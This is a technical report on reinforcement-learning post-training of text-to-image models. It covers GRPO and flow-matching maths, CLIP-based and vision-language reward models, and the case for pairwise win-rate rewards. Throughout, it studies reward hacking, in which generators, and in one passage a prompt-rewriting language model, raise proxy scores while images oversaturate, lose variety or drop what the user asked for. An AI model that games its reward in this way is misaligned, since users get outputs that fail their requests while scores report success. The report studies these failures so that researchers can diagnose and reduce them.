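# Pointwise and pairwise rewards, and reward hacking, in reinforcement learning for text-to-image models

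## How an image generator is trained against a score

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX or Qwen-Image, turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It first learns what pictures look like in general from a very large collection of captioned images. This training does not directly teach it which of two plausible pictures a person would prefer, and it leaves many errors of counting and arrangement. Developers therefore often add a second stage of training by reinforcement learning. The model makes pictures, a scorer scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that pictures like the high-scoring ones become more likely. People are too slow and too expensive to score every picture, so the scorer is usually another neural network, called a reward model, trained on human judgements collected beforehand.

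The method has spread quickly. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 on one version of it, covering images, video, speech and 3D objects. A persistent problem is that scores can keep rising while the images get worse. Researchers disagree about the cause and have proposed different remedies, including rewarding comparisons between images instead of scores, changing how the algorithm normalises scores, training better calibrated scorers, combining several scorers, and limiting how far the generator may move from its starting point.

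### From noise to image in steps

Most current generators are flow-matching models, close relatives of the older diffusion models. To train one, developers take a real image $x_0$ and a sample of pure random noise $x_1$ and blend them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

A network $v_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ learns to predict the direction from image to noise, $x_1 - x_0$, from the blend. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from noise at $t=1$ and takes small steps against the predicted direction until it reaches $t=0$. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 40 steps by default.

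Reinforcement learning works by making good actions more probable, so it needs actions whose probabilities the algorithm can compute. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) finds such actions in the denoising steps of a diffusion model. Nobody can compute the exact probability of a finished image under the model. The probability of a single denoising step is easier to compute, because the sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian distribution, which has a simple formula. The paper therefore treats the whole denoising run as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt, the time and the current noisy image. The action is the next image, and the policy is the Gaussian that produces it. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the finished image is scored.

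Flow-matching models did not fit this scheme, because their usual sampler is deterministic: the same starting noise always leads to the same picture. That leaves little for the algorithm to explore, and it makes the step probabilities costly to compute. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved both problems by adding noise to each step:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_t + u\,\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;z, \qquad u = v + \frac{\sigma_t^2\,\bigl(x_t + (1-t)\,v\bigr)}{2t}.$$

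Here $v$ is short for the network's prediction $v_\theta(x_t,t)$, $\Delta t$ is the step in time (negative, since $t$ runs down from 1 to 0), $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ sets the strength of the noise, with the constant $a$ chosen by the developer. The term with $\sigma_t^2$ compensates for the added noise, so that the distribution of possible images at every time $t$ matches that of the original sampler. Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian, so the scheme of states and actions applies. *DanceGRPO* (2025) adapted the same algorithm to diffusion models and flow models in parallel work. Liu and colleagues also found that 10 steps are enough for training, instead of the full 40, and that the resulting rougher images still provide a usable training signal.

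### One round of GRPO

Both works use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that comes from language model training. Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. GRPO has no critic and instead takes its baseline from the scores of several answers to the same question (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

For images, the sampler draws $G$ pictures for one prompt $c$. This set is the group. The scorer gives each picture $x_0^i$ a reward $R_i = R(x_0^i,c)$, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

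$$\hat A^i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

A picture's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward $\mu$, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards. Suppose four pictures score 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 4.4. Their mean is 3.5 and their standard deviation about 0.52, so the advantages are roughly −0.76, −0.57, −0.38 and +1.72. Training will make the fourth picture more likely and the other three less likely. Adding ten points to every score, or doubling every score, would leave the advantages unchanged, because they depend only on how the scores compare within the group. Dividing by a very small standard deviation can turn trivial differences in score into large advantages, and the case for pairwise rewards starts from this observation.

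Flow-GRPO's published code departs from the formula. *CANDOR* (2026) notes that it subtracts the group's mean but divides by the global standard deviation, taken over a whole batch of many prompts, plus a constant of 0.0001. In *Think Before You Score* (2026), Bai, Tang and colleagues used the global standard deviation for two of the three text-to-image generators they trained but switched that option off for the third, FLUX.1-dev.

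The update then maximises a clipped objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i,\,t}\Bigl(m_t^i - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Bigr)\right],$$

$$m_t^i = \min\bigl(\hat A^i\, r_t^i,\ \hat A^i \operatorname{clip}(r_t^i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

$$r_t^i = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^i \mid x_t^i, c)}{p_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(x_{t-1}^i \mid x_t^i, c)}.$$

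The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and groups. The sum runs over all $G$ pictures and all $T$ denoising steps, which $t$ now counts, and $m_t^i$ is the contribution of step $t$ of picture $i$. The ratio $r_t^i$ is the probability of that step under the current weights $\theta$ divided by its probability under the weights $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$ that produced the picture, so it starts at 1. If the picture has a positive advantage, raising the ratio increases the objective until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$, where the clip removes any further gain. If the advantage is negative, lowering the ratio increases the objective until the ratio reaches $1-\varepsilon$. Clipping keeps a single update small. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the distance between the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ and the original one, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Bai and colleagues,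 for example, used groups of 24 pictures, ten sampling steps, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, and $\beta = 0$, which turns the penalty off.

Every step in generating an image gets the same advantage, because the scorer rates only the finished image. Liu, He and Li point out a drawback of this: the early steps that fix the layout and the late steps that refine the texture get equal credit, regardless of which ones improved the score.

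### Two families of scorer

The first scorers were based on CLIP, a pair of encoders that turn an image and a caption into two vectors in the same space. The cosine of the angle between the vectors measures how well the image and caption match. *Human Preference Score* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on people's choices among two to four images for the same prompt and used 100 times that cosine as the score. *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2, 2023) did the same with a larger CLIP model and a larger set of choices. PickScore, which many reinforcement learning experiments use, is also a CLIP model tuned on human choices. These scorers are small and return a continuous number, but they are poor at recognizing what an image contains. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by scoring the same image against two prompts, one right and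 one wrong. On WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations such as whether one object is above another, HPSv2 gave the right prompt the higher score in 50.0% of cases and PickScore in 50.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Vision-language scorers build on a language model that reads the image and the prompt together. One way to get a number out of such a model is to attach a small scoring network to its internal features, as Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, did. HPSv3 reached 85.9% on the same spatial test. That is a large gain over the CLIP family, though Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model with no preference training, reached 97.0%. Another way uses the model's own answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so a developer can ask it "Is this a good image of: …?" and read off the probability of "Yes". Hong, Kao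 and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an image contains artifacts and took the probability of "no" divided by the summed probabilities of "yes" and "no". With a rating scale the score becomes an average. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, use

$$R(x,c) = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot p(s \mid x, c),$$

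where $p(s \mid x,c)$ is the probability of the token for rating $s$. If the model puts 10% on 2, 20% on 3, 50% on 4 and 20% on 5, the score is 3.8.

The average matters because the ratings a model writes out are coarse. According to Su and colleagues, UnifiedReward, a widely used vision-language scorer, can give only whole-number ratings to single images. Coarse ratings produce ties, and when every image in a group ties, every image's advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group. When Bai and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, a general model, write out scores for single images, it gave both images the same score in 40.9% of the pairs on one benchmark and 56.6% on another. The scorer they trained reduced those shares to 12.2% and 20.7%.

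### Three meanings of "pairwise"

In the literature, "pairwise" can describe how the scorer is trained, how it is used, or how the generator is rewarded. These are separate choices, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

**Pairwise training** concerns labels and loss. Annotators look at two images for one prompt and pick the better. The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which says that the preferred image $x_w$ beats the other image $x_l$ with probability

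$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\bigl(R(x_w,c) - R(x_l,c)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Training minimises $-\log P$ over all the recorded choices. Su and colleagues point out that the formula assumes a preference depends only on the separate quality of each image, not on any interaction between the two. This assumption lets a scorer learn from pairs and still give each image its own score. The alternative is to collect an absolute rating $y$ for each image and minimise the squared error $(R(x,c)-y)^2$.

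**Pairwise judging** refers to the input a scorer takes when it is in use. A pointwise scorer takes the prompt and one image and returns a number. A pairwise judge takes the prompt and two images together and outputs which one is better, without giving either image its own number.

A scorer can be trained on pairs of images and then used to score one image at a time. Suppose the prompt asks for a brown dog to the left of a blue bicycle, and annotators prefer image A to image B. During training, an HPSv3-style scorer processes each image separately and returns, say, 7.1 for A and 6.3 for B. The difference of 0.8 gives A a winning probability of 0.69, and the loss pushes A's score up and B's down. (HPSv3 itself predicts a mean and a spread for each image and averages the probability over both, so that doubtful labels do less harm.) Later, in reinforcement learning, the generator draws a new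 dog and bicycle, and the scorer returns 6.9 with no other picture present. In this report, a model with pairwise training and pointwise use is called a pairwise-trained scorer. A pairwise judge, by contrast, would take A and B in a single input and answer "A".

**A pairwise reward** concerns what the algorithm receives. In the method of Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, a pairwise judge compares the images in a group with one another, and the reward of image $i$ is its win rate:

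$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\mathbf{1}\bigl(x_0^i \succ x_0^j\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the judge prefers image $i$ to image $j$ and 0 otherwise. The win rate then takes the place of $R$ in the advantage formula. It keeps the order of the images and throws away the distances. Take the four pictures that scored 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 4.4, and suppose the judge ranks them the same way. Their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their advantages about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The third picture, which training on scores would have made less likely, now becomes more likely.

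A researcher can compute win rates from pointwise scores, without a pairwise judge, by counting how many of the other images each image outscores. An experiment that replaces pointwise scores with a pairwise judge's win rates therefore changes both the model that judges the images and the form of the reward.

| Scorer or method | Labels in training | Input when in use | Reward to the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
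| *Human Preference Score v2* | choices between two images | one image | its score |
| HPSv3 (Ma and colleagues) | choices between two images | one image | its score |
| Aesthetic scorer of Xu and colleagues | absolute ratings | one image | its expected rating |
| Scorer of Bai and colleagues | absolute ratings, then choices | one image | its score |
| Pref-GRPO (Wang and colleagues) | choices between two images | two images | win rate |

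Some reward models can both rate single images and compare images. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) trained UnifiedReward on both tasks, and the instruction determines which kind of answer it gives. A model trained on only one task may not do the other well. Su and colleagues prompted UnifiedReward-Think, a successor trained only on comparisons, to rate single images. Its ratings agreed with human choices 53.6% of the time, less often than plain CLIP at 57.1%.

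Pairwise judging also takes more evaluations. Bai and colleagues count $G$ evaluations per group for a pointwise scorer and $G(G-1)/2$ for a full set of comparisons. For a group of 24, that is 24 evaluations against 276, or 552 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Checking both orders is useful because the order can affect the verdict. When the same researchers swapped the two images, Qwen3.5-9B changed its verdict on 54.7% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected from random verdicts, and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so on about a quarter. Both are general models that were not trained to judge images, so these results suggest a risk in pairwise judging but do not measure the specialised judge in Pref-GRPO.

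### Reward hacking and its symptoms

The true aim is to generate pictures that people would find good and faithful to the prompt, and a scorer only approximates their judgement. Hong and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy until performance on the true objective gets worse. If $R$ is the scorer's reward and $Q$ is the quality it approximates, hacking begins when the average of $R$ over the generator's pictures keeps rising while the average of $Q$ falls. A rising reward alone does not prove hacking, since $R$ and $Q$ often rise together early in training. Liu and colleagues also count a loss of diversity as hacking, which widens the definition from single pictures to the whole range of pictures a model can make. Nobody can measure $Q$ directly, so researchers rely on human raters or on other scorers that have flaws of their own.

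*Oversaturation*, one of three recurring symptoms of reward hacking, is unnaturally intense colour that can be seen in a single picture. Hong and colleagues saw it in a generator they trained on the Human Preference Score, which produced striking colours but rendered objects and their positions less accurately.

*Aesthetic collapse* is the convergence of a model's outputs on one style. Liu and colleagues observed it when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore without the penalty for moving away from the original model. Their measures of image quality did not drop, but different starting noise produced nearly identical images. A scorer that rates one image at a time cannot detect this, because each image may be good by itself.

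*Prompt drift* is the loss of content that the prompt asked for, and detecting it requires comparing the image with the prompt. In an example from Su and colleagues, the prompt asked for a flat vector logo on a white background, but a generator trained on HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background.

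## What happens when CLIP-based and vision-language scores are maximised

### Early reports

Researchers encountered reward hacking as soon as they began training image generators on learned scores. The first three methods, ReFL, DRaFT and DDPO, date from 2023. ImageReward introduced ReFL along with a preference scorer built on BLIP, an image-text encoder similar to CLIP. ReFL computes how small changes to the image would change the score, then uses this gradient to update the generator's weights. DRaFT also used the scorer's gradient. DDPO, by Black and colleagues, needed only the score, and one of its rewards was an aesthetic score computed from CLIP features. Hong and colleagues later noted that generators trained with DRaFT sometimes lost diversity and produced visual patterns specific to the reward. Another group working around 2023 suspected that gradient methods were more vulnerable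 to reward hacking, because the gradient gives the generator direct access to the scorer's weak points.

A common defence was to stop training early. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that this halts a run before it collapses but does not remove the cause. The problem persisted after researchers began using GRPO for image generation in 2025. *DanceGRPO* reports that training on HPSv2.1 alone, an update of HPSv2, produced oversaturated pictures. It therefore added a plain CLIP score to the reward, and *E-GRPO* (2026) does the same for that reason.

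### One generator, two scorers

Wang and colleagues compared CLIP-based and vision-language scorers on a single generator, the open flow-matching model FLUX.1-dev. They trained it with Flow-GRPO on 5,000 prompts, using groups of eight images. One run used HPSv2, a CLIP-based scorer, and another used UnifiedReward, a vision-language scorer.

Both scores rose and both sets of pictures went wrong, in different ways. Under HPSv2, image quality collapsed at around step 160 into severe oversaturation while the reward went on climbing. Under UnifiedReward the change was more gradual: the pictures drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. (The same generator trained on win rates showed neither fault.)

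The two runs also differed in how well the pictures matched their prompts. Wang and colleagues measured this with UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts. Each prompt has one to five testpoints, such as the number of objects or their relative positions. They used Gemini-2.5-Pro, a general vision-language model, to check whether the picture satisfied each testpoint. They also used two older benchmarks, GenEval and T2I-CompBench. Higher scores are better on all three benchmarks.

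| Measure | FLUX.1-dev, untrained | Trained on HPSv2 | Trained on UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench, overall | 61.30 | 58.77 | 63.62 |
| UniGenBench, requested style | 83.90 | 75.20 | 86.10 |
| UniGenBench, layout | 71.83 | 67.91 | 73.51 |
| GenEval, overall | 62.92 | 59.31 | 67.28 |
| GenEval, counting | 71.56 | 62.81 | 72.25 |
| T2I-CompBench, texture | 62.66 | 66.13 | 67.44 |
| T2I-CompBench, 2D spatial relations | 28.01 | 22.06 | 28.91 |

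Maximising HPSv2 made the generator worse at counting, at most kinds of spatial arrangement and especially at producing the requested style. It improved texture and shape, which are properties of single objects. This pattern is consistent with Su and colleagues' finding that HPSv2 judged spatial relations no better than chance, so it could hardly have rewarded the generator for getting them right. However, GenEval's position score rose slightly, from 18.5 to 21.0, which does not fit the pattern.

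Training on UnifiedReward raised scores on all ten UniGenBench dimensions even as the images drifted darker, so a generator can follow its prompts better while its images look worse. UniGenBench is unlikely to detect the darkening because its testpoints concern requested content, and prompts rarely ask for natural lighting. The evidence for the darkening is a series of sample images, which clearly show the change but not how often it occurs. Other automatic scorers cannot settle the matter, since PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic score rose even for the oversaturated model.

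### Taste, detection and matching as rewards

HPSv2 and UnifiedReward differ in both what they measure and how they are built, so the FLUX.1-dev runs cannot show which difference mattered. Hong and colleagues (January 2026) compared rewards chosen to measure different things. Their generator was Janus-Pro-1B, which produces an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, like a language model writing text, rather than by removing noise. They trained it separately on three rewards: HPS, as a proxy for human taste; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checked whether the objects named in the prompt were present; and a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The runs lasted about 3,000 steps, and the researchers tracked the generator on eight metrics throughout.

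Each generator improved on the reward it was trained on and mostly declined on other measures. Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score but lowered the scores for correct objects and for agreement with the prompt. Shortly after step 1,200, that run's metrics began to collapse. The runs trained on the detector and the matching scorer improved steadily on their own rewards but declined on HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of image quality. None of the rewards consistently raised PickScore, UnifiedReward or VQAScore, which estimates how well image and text agree.

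Training on HPS produced oversaturated images, while training on the detector or the matching scorer produced plain scenes built around a central object, which were less varied and less realistic. The matching scorer is a vision-language model, but training on it led to failures similar to those from the object detector, which contains no language model that reads images. The type of failure therefore seems to depend at least as much on what a scorer rewards as on the kind of network it uses.

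Every run produced images with broken structure, including a run that combined HPS with the detector. Hong and colleagues show misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, objects with overlapping outlines and a human body fused with a bear's head. In their view, all current rewards fail to detect these artifacts, and the generator exploits this.

The paper's own figures support a weaker claim, that the rewards failed to teach Janus-Pro-1B sound structure, but not that they made its structure worse. On WISE, a benchmark that combines marks for consistency with the prompt (70%), realism (20%) and aesthetics (10%), all the trained generators beat the original. Janus-Pro-1B's overall score rose from 0.278 to 0.359 with HPS, 0.329 with the detector and 0.370 with the matching scorer. Its realism mark also rose, from 0.355 to between 0.410 and 0.475. Janus-Pro-1B is a small model that makes many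 mistakes even before reinforcement learning.

### When a scorer cannot tell two pictures apart

To find out why the rewards failed, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images and tested the scorers on them. Both images in a pair were made for the same prompt, and human annotators had judged one free of artifacts and the other flawed. A scorer received 1 if it scored the clean image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it scored the flawed image higher. The last column below leaves out ties.

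| Scorer | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy | Right when not tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Matching scorer | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

UnifiedReward's overall accuracy is slightly lower than that of ImageReward, an older and much simpler scorer, because UnifiedReward gave both images the same score in 92 pairs. In the 110 pairs where its scores differed, it was right 78% of the time, ten percentage points better than ImageReward. It has some ability to recognise a broken picture, but its scores often don't reflect this, as one would expect of a scorer that rates single images in whole numbers.

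If a scorer gives images the same score with or without artifacts, training does not discourage the artifacts, and they can spread whenever they accompany something the scorer rewards. Suppose four images in a group score 4, 4, 4 and 3. The mean is 3.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the first three each have an advantage of +0.58 and the last −1.73. If one of the images that scored 4 shows a person with three arms, training reinforces it as strongly as the two clean ones.

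HPS produced no ties and scored the flawed image higher in 94 of 202 pairs. When this happens within a group, the flawed image receives the larger advantage, and the update pushes the generator toward it. Because HPS is right about as often as it is wrong, the pushes toward and away from flawed images nearly cancel on average, and the generator gets no reliable guidance on structure.

The test may understate how often ties occur in training, because Hong and colleagues chose pairs with a clear contrast and images in a real group may differ less.

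### Prompt drift under HPSv3

HPSv3 is a cleaner test of whether a vision-language backbone prevents reward hacking, because it learned from the same kind of human choices as HPSv2 but judges spatial relations far better. Several groups reported in 2026 that much of the hacking remains with HPSv3, which suggests that weak image understanding is not the only cause.

In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, using either HPSv3, a vision-language scorer, or PickScore, a CLIP-based one, as the reward. They used groups of 24 images and trained for up to 500 steps. One prompt asked only for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. The generator trained on HPSv3 added a person, and the picture still scored highly. On UniGenBench++, a successor to UniGenBench, training on HPSv3 lowered the overall result from 61.0 to 58.8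 on short prompts and from 64.0 to 62.6 on long ones. Training on PickScore left the short-prompt result at 61.0 and raised the long-prompt result to 64.4.

On the short prompts of TIIF, however, a second instruction-following benchmark in the same paper, training with HPSv3 raised the overall score from 65.3 to 68.8, slightly above the 68.3 reached with PickScore. Much of the gain came from rendering written text, where the score rose from 45.7 to 62.0. The HPSv3 generator's style score on short prompts fell from 87.6 to 81.2 on UniGenBench++ but rose from 70.0 to 76.7 on TIIF. HPSv3 training evidently improves some kinds of instruction-following and damages others, so the overall score depends on the mix of prompts.

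The clearest evidence of prompt drift comes from *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (Lim and Gandelsman, 2026), which kept Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev frozen and trained a language model to choose their settings. The four settings were the wording of the prompt at each stage of denoising, a "negative prompt" listing things to avoid, how strongly the prompt steers the image, and the noise schedule. Lim and Gandelsman did one training run for each setting on each generator, eight in total, and compared the resulting images with those made under default settings, using HPSv3 and Gemini 3 Flash, a general vision-language model, as judges.

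When HPSv3 supplied the reward, it rated the new images above the default ones in six of the eight runs. Gemini rated the default images higher in four of those six. The widest gap came from rewriting prompts for FLUX.1-dev, where the new images won 67.5% of comparisons according to HPSv3 and 12.5% according to Gemini. The new images were often attractive but no longer showed what the user had asked for.

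Disagreement between two automatic judges doesn't show which one is wrong, but Lim and Gandelsman also give an example that anyone can check. For a prompt requesting a White House hallway in the style of a black-and-white film, HPSv3 gave a colour image 10.95 and a black-and-white one 9.28. A scorer with that preference will reward any system that learns to ignore such details, whether it changes the generator's weights or rewrites the prompt. Freezing the generator preserves its ability to draw the requested image, but a language model can still rewrite the prompt to leave out what the user requested.

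Oversaturation also persists. In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev by passing HPSv3's gradient into the generator, and their sample pictures show oversaturated colour and fine-grained visual noise. They also describe a significant drop on UniGenBench, but the score after HPSv3 training, 58.50, is low compared with the 62.17 of their own method, which trains the generator to imitate example images. In the same set-up, untrained FLUX.1-dev scored 51.84, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same example images reached 58.22. The images therefore got visibly worse without any loss in prompt-following compared with the original model, much as in the UnifiedReward run of Wang and colleagues.

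### Do larger scorers resist hacking?

These results all come from scorers of modest size. HPSv3, for instance, is built on a model with 7 billion parameters. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *RewardDance* that larger scorers are the remedy. They trained vision-language scorers with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters. Each scorer is given the new image and a good reference image for the same prompt, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes" as the answer to whether the new image is better. They used ReFL rather than GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev and Seedream 3.0, the latter a proprietary model from ByteDance, where the researchers work.

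Human evaluators checked whether the key elements of each prompt appeared in the pictures, and their marks rose with the size of the scorer:

| Generator | No training | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0 | 70.7 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 84.8 |

This is good evidence that training with larger scorers makes generators follow prompts better, and it comes from human judgments rather than another automatic judge. The effect is strong for Seedream and modest for FLUX.1-dev, where increasing the scorer from 2 billion to 26 billion parameters added 1.2 points.

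Wu and colleagues write that their large scorers keep a high reward variance during training, "proving their resistance to hacking". They calculate the variance over a sliding window of 1,000 training iterations. It stays high with the 26B scorer but falls almost to zero late in training with the 1B and 2B scorers. They take this fall as a sign that the generator has settled on uniform, high-scoring pictures.

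Reward variance is a doubtful proxy for diversity. A window of 1,000 iterations covers many prompts, some harder than others, so a generator that draws everything in one style can still earn varied scores. A larger scorer may also give scores nearer to 0 or 1, which alone would widen the spread for the same pictures. In the runs of Kao and colleagues, the rewards from HPSv3 varied much more than those from PickScore throughout training, yet HPSv3 was the scorer whose generator declined on UniGenBench++. The two scorers use different scales, so the comparison is loose, but high variance clearly did not prevent the decline. Kao and colleagues interpret the high variance as noise in the training signal.

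*RewardDance* gives evidence that larger scorers improve prompt-following, but leaves open whether they prevent reward hacking. Its human ratings cover only agreement with the prompt, which can improve while a generator's pictures turn dark. The ratings also do not show the small scorers failing, since even the 1B scorer left both generators better than before. To show that scale prevents hacking, an experiment would have to train for long enough that a small scorer visibly ruins the pictures, and then have people rate colour, realism and variety for every size of scorer.

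### What a vision-language scorer changes

Aesthetic collapse is the symptom with the least evidence, because detecting it requires comparing many images for one prompt. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without the penalty for deviating from the original model. One reward was PickScore. The other came from asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, whether the image matched its caption, and was based on the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

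Diversity fell under both rewards, but faster with PickScore than with the vision-language model. This may be partly because the vision-language reward was harder to raise, so its generator had changed less at any given point in training. The vision-language reward led to better agreement with prompts on a separate benchmark, while PickScore led to higher HPSv2 scores, though HPSv2 shares PickScore's design and many of its likely biases.

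Two of the three classic symptoms therefore depend on which vision-language scorer a developer picks. Loss of prompt content lessens under UnifiedReward and when the reward comes from asking a model directly about the caption, but it returns under HPSv3. Images became dark rather than oversaturated under UnifiedReward, while oversaturation returned under HPSv3. The third symptom, loss of variety, slows but continues. HPSv3, like HPSv2 and PickScore, was trained on human choices between pictures, and people may well choose the more striking picture over the more accurate one. A stronger vision-language model trained on such choices can learn the same preference.

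HPSv3's language model is probably not the cause of the unrequested people in the pictures produced by training on it. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a scorer built on a diffusion model, without a vision-language model. Late in training, at step 780, the generator trained on this scorer also inserted people the prompt had not mentioned, and its style drifted toward animation. The scorer, too, tended to rate an attractive picture with a small mismatch above a plainer one that followed the prompt strictly. The dark style under UnifiedReward has no parallel among the other scorers and may be specific to that model.

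Some damage comes from the training algorithm rather than the scorer. When McAllister and colleagues trained with Flow-GRPO on the sum of their two rewards, grid-like patterns appeared in the pictures, faded and came back, and were severe around epoch 830. They never saw these patterns when they trained for equally long on the same reward with their own algorithm. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) shows horizontal and vertical stripes in pictures from models trained with DanceGRPO, and traces the decline in image quality to a failure of the clipping step in the update. Changing only the scorer is unlikely to fix such faults.

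## The case for pairwise preference rewards

Training FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 and with UnifiedReward damaged its pictures in different ways, but GRPO turned both sets of scores into advantages with the same formula. Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to this step. In *Pref-GRPO*, released in August 2025 and later revised, they argue that pointwise scorers give similar pictures almost the same score, that GRPO inflates the tiny differences, and that training then pushes the generator toward whatever produced them. They propose rewarding a picture for winning comparisons instead of for its score.

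### How a small difference becomes a large advantage

The pictures in a group come from one prompt and one generator, so they tend to look alike and get similar scores from a pointwise scorer. The advantage of picture $i$ is $\hat A^i = (R_i-\mu)/\sigma$, where $R_i$ is its score and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores.

The effect of $\sigma$ on training is easiest to see at the start of an update, when every probability ratio is 1 and the clip does nothing. Leaving out the penalty for moving away from the original model, the group contributes this gradient:

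$$g = \frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i,t}\hat A^i\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x^i_{t-1}\mid x^i_t,c) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i,t}(R_i-\mu)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x^i_{t-1}\mid x^i_t,c).$$

As the scores approach one another, the differences $R_i-\mu$ shrink, but $1/\sigma$ grows at the same rate and cancels the shrinkage. A group whose scores barely differ can therefore change the generator as much as a group with clear differences. Wang and colleagues call the resulting advantages illusory.

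Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, accept this diagnosis and illustrate it with two groups of four pictures, scored by how well CLIP matches each picture to the prompt:

| | Wide group | Narrow group |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.360, 0.370, 0.380, 0.390 | 0.366, 0.367, 0.368, 0.369 |
| Mean | 0.375 | 0.3675 |
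| Standard deviation | 0.01118 | 0.001118 |
| Lowest score minus mean | −0.015 | −0.0015 |
| Advantages | −1.342, −0.447, 0.447, 1.342 | −1.342, −0.447, 0.447, 1.342 |

The reward differences and the standard deviation in the narrow group are both a tenth as large as in the wide group, so the advantages are identical. Sun and colleagues think the wide group is more likely to give the generator a real signal, while the differences in the narrow group may be noise.

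In a group of $G$ pictures, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is about 2.65 for a group of eight. Even so, normalization does harm because it gives weak evidence the same weight as strong evidence. Suppose each score is the sum of a picture's true quality and a scorer error with a standard deviation of 0.001. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.01 within the group, errors account for about 1% of the variance in the scores. If the pictures are so alike that this standard deviation is only 0.0005, errors account for 80% of the variance, and the advantages are mostly noise.

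A consistent bias in the scorer would add up over thousands of groups, whereas purely random errors would largely cancel. For example, if a scorer gives a tiny bonus for richer colour, the bonus rarely changes the order of pictures that differ in substance. But when the pictures in a group are otherwise alike, the bonus decides their order, and the most colourful one receives a full-sized advantage. Every such group pushes the generator in the same direction, and these groups become more common as training makes its pictures more alike. This would explain how a slight bias in HPSv2 could lead to severe oversaturation.

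In support of this account, Wang and colleagues report that scores within a group varied less under HPSv2 than under UnifiedReward, and that the HPSv2 run collapsed sooner. This is the order they predict, but the two scorers have different scales. Multiplying every HPSv2 score by ten would widen its spread tenfold without changing any of the advantages. The relevant quantity is the size of the real differences relative to the scorer's errors, which the variance of the scores does not measure.

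### Rewarding wins instead of scores

Pref-GRPO changes only the reward and leaves the rest of GRPO as it was:

1. The generator draws $G$ pictures for a prompt.
2. The algorithm forms every possible pair of them, 28 for a group of eight.
3. For each pair, a pairwise judge reads the prompt, looks at both pictures and picks the better one.
4. Each picture's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won.
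5. The algorithm turns the win rates into advantages and updates the generator as usual.

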